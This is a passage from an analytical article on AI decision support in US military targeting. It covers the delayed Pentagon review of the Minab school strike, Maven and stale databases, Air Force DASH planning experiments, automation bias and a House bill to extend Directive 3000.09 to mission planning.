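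The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, nearly nine months after the strike. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, so late discovery doesn't explain the delay. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military put off a related review of its intelligence. More than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified account in July, and the Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked in March whether AI had played a role, Central Command declined to comment.

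Palantir's denial and the reports of over-reliance on AI could both be true. If a database still listed the school as a military building, and Maven passed that entry on as designed, the software did not malfunction. It would still have contributed to the deaths if it presented the building as a target without giving the age of the record. The logs should show whether this happened, who reviewed the target, and for how long.

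The mistake can also happen without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which happened partly because US databases hadn't been updated after the embassy moved three years earlier. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such errors often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up the errors if it simply copies the way militaries already work.

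Time may not have been the main obstacle. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a target with a recent satellite picture and search for the names of nearby buildings. Checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, so 21 analysts could check the first day's list in one eight-hour shift. If ten minutes is roughly right, the US military could easily have made the check at Minab, and it is more useful to ask why nobody did, or why nobody acted on the result.

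Even a very low error rate would not have prevented this. If Minab had been the only such mistake among 13,000 targets, which nobody outside the Pentagon can confirm, the error rate would be below 0.01%. By the earlier calculation for the battery, testers would need about 39,000 targets without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that a system makes fewer than one mistake in 13,000.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a report in The Yeshiva World, a small community news site. Comparing every old record with a new satellite picture would be a very good use of AI, and might well have detected the wall. But an AI check, like a second human reviewer, has to use new evidence.

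### Human and machine plans compared

In a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), the US Air Force has tested people and software on the same battle management problems, such as choosing which aircraft and weapons to send against a threat. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in September 2025 that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the people produced three in about 16 minutes. Per plan, the software was about 400 times faster.

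However, some of its plans would have failed. According to Claude, the errors tended to be subtle, such as choosing a sensor that doesn't work well in that day's weather. Such mistakes worry planners more than absurd ones because a tired officer will notice a target in the wrong country but may well miss that an infrared sensor is a poor choice on a cloudy day.

The Air Force later published much better figures. The best software produced plans up to 90% faster than traditional methods, and 97% of its plans were viable. People took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable. The result is impressive, but the comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several programs against people in general. The Air Force also designed the problems used in the experiments, and no enemy was feeding the software false data.

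Given these results, the bottleneck moves from writing plans to checking them. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to check a plan properly. Checking ten plans then takes 50 minutes, three times as long as people needed to write three of their own. If each plan has a 97% chance of being viable, there is about a 26% chance (1 − 0.97^10) that at least one of the ten is not. The officer could save time by stopping at the first plan that passes, which would usually take five minutes. But then the commander would get only one plan to approve, and the other nine would go unused.

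If the commander wants to choose among three sound plans, finding them takes about 15 minutes when 97% of the software's plans are viable and about 31 minutes when 48% are. More reliable software can therefore save the officer more time than extra options do. A headquarters that doesn't check the plans because the software is usually right can finish in eight seconds, but it will sometimes send the wrong sensor into the clouds.

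### Narrowing the choice, or freeing people to make it

Critics of fast decision support argue that the software makes the important choices when it merges, labels and ranks information, before the commander sees anything. The commander can refuse a request but would need a reason, and the screen may not show one. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, makes refusal even less likely.

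Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who act as checks on one another. He said software may take the same factors into account, but it is nearly impossible to see how it reached its answer. On this view, removing 1,980 of the 2,000 people eliminated some waste but also some protection, since one of them might have known that the building was a school.

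Supporters reply that human staffs have always narrowed commanders' choices by filtering reports, ranking targets and writing recommendations, and that they too made mistakes and hid their doubts. Cooper says that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", while AI cuts processes that took hours or days to seconds. If software does the searching and copying, the staff can spend those hours judging whether an attack is wise. Maven's users have also shown that they can question the software. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it.

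This reply seems right about what the software makes possible, but the outcome depends on how a headquarters uses the time saved. Suppose a staff has 200 hours of work available each day and needs ten hours to prepare a target, so it can prepare 20 targets a day. If software cuts the preparation to one hour, the same staff can prepare 200 targets with no more thought about each, or prepare 20 and spend nine extra hours checking each one. Most headquarters would do something in between.

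The Pentagon seems to have mostly chosen more targets. The Army set its goal in decisions per hour, and the general who first championed Maven at the corps judged its developers by the efficiency of targeting. Feldstein thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". O'Connor reports that by July Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", while Iran went on attacking US forces. A ranked list doesn't help with this problem, because it has a top entry however little the remaining targets are worth. The headquarters needs the software to show how valuable each target is, and someone has to be willing to stop the strikes when no remaining target is worth bombing.

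A force could test whether its commanders are really deciding by planting errors during exercises, as it could for the battery's operators. Testers could slip 20 bad requests into a normal day's work, including one for a school that an old record lists as military and one for a bridge that refugees are using. If the staff and commander together stop only four, the commander's approval adds little protection, however carefully the rules describe it. Testers could then give the same people twice as long, or show them the date of each piece of evidence, and see which helps more. The force should also be concerned if a commander has approved 500 requests in a row, because although the requests may all have been sound, it is also possible that nobody was reading them.

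Lewis would put more effort into what happens after the strike. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Maven can store damage assessments, so a force could use them to learn which kinds of records tend to be wrong. Lewis also says militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

### Ammunition and air planning

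Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the Pentagon to use decision support for more than targeting. They first propose using it to resupply artillery units with ammunition. Maven lets artillery fire sooner and more often, so units run out of ammunition sooner. Software could predict which units will run short and propose deliveries. Resupply mistakes would usually be easier to correct than a mistaken strike, since a unit that receives the wrong shells can report it the same day. But they can still kill people, for example if the software sends lorries down a road the enemy is watching.

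Their second proposal concerns the joint air tasking cycle, the process that decides which aircraft attack what. It takes 72 hours, and they think software could shorten it considerably. The cycle includes developing targets and choosing weapons for them, so this proposal stays close to targeting. If the cycle took one day, civilians would benefit because pilots would attack on information one day old instead of three, but there would also be two fewer days in which somebody might notice a mistake. Much depends on whether planners keep a fixed time for the last check or let it shrink with the rest of the cycle.

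They consider access to data a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Much of the data these tools would need is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats. Connecting these files would be useful, but it would also give headquarters hundreds of new records of uncertain age, because a spreadsheet that a unit stopped updating in March looks the same as one it updated this morning.

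### What the House would require

Directive 3000.09 does not cover decision support. The House Armed Services Committee tried to change that in its version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, and to write or revise guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The text lists operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage.

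Clark calls this a "big change", and the wording is broad. It would cover Maven, the software at the invented headquarters, and probably a tool that plans air attacks. It might cover a weather forecast, if it determines which target aircraft attack that night. The ammunition tool would be a borderline case, because guns can't fire without shells. Officials would have to decide what counts as a material influence, and could interpret the term narrowly enough to exclude most of the software.

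Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, thinks the use of AI in planning "begs for legislative oversight", but worries that the military will be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves. His concern is fair for rules that set an error rate or name a technology, but it applies much less to a rule about what the commander sees.

The provision was not yet law in early December 2026. It leaves the content of the guidelines largely to the Pentagon, which could satisfy it with another general phrase about human judgment. A more useful guideline would require every strike request to show the date of its newest independent evidence, and would block any request whose evidence is older than the commander's limit. If the press reports are right, even a five-year limit would have delayed the request to strike the school in Minab until someone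 checked a recent image.
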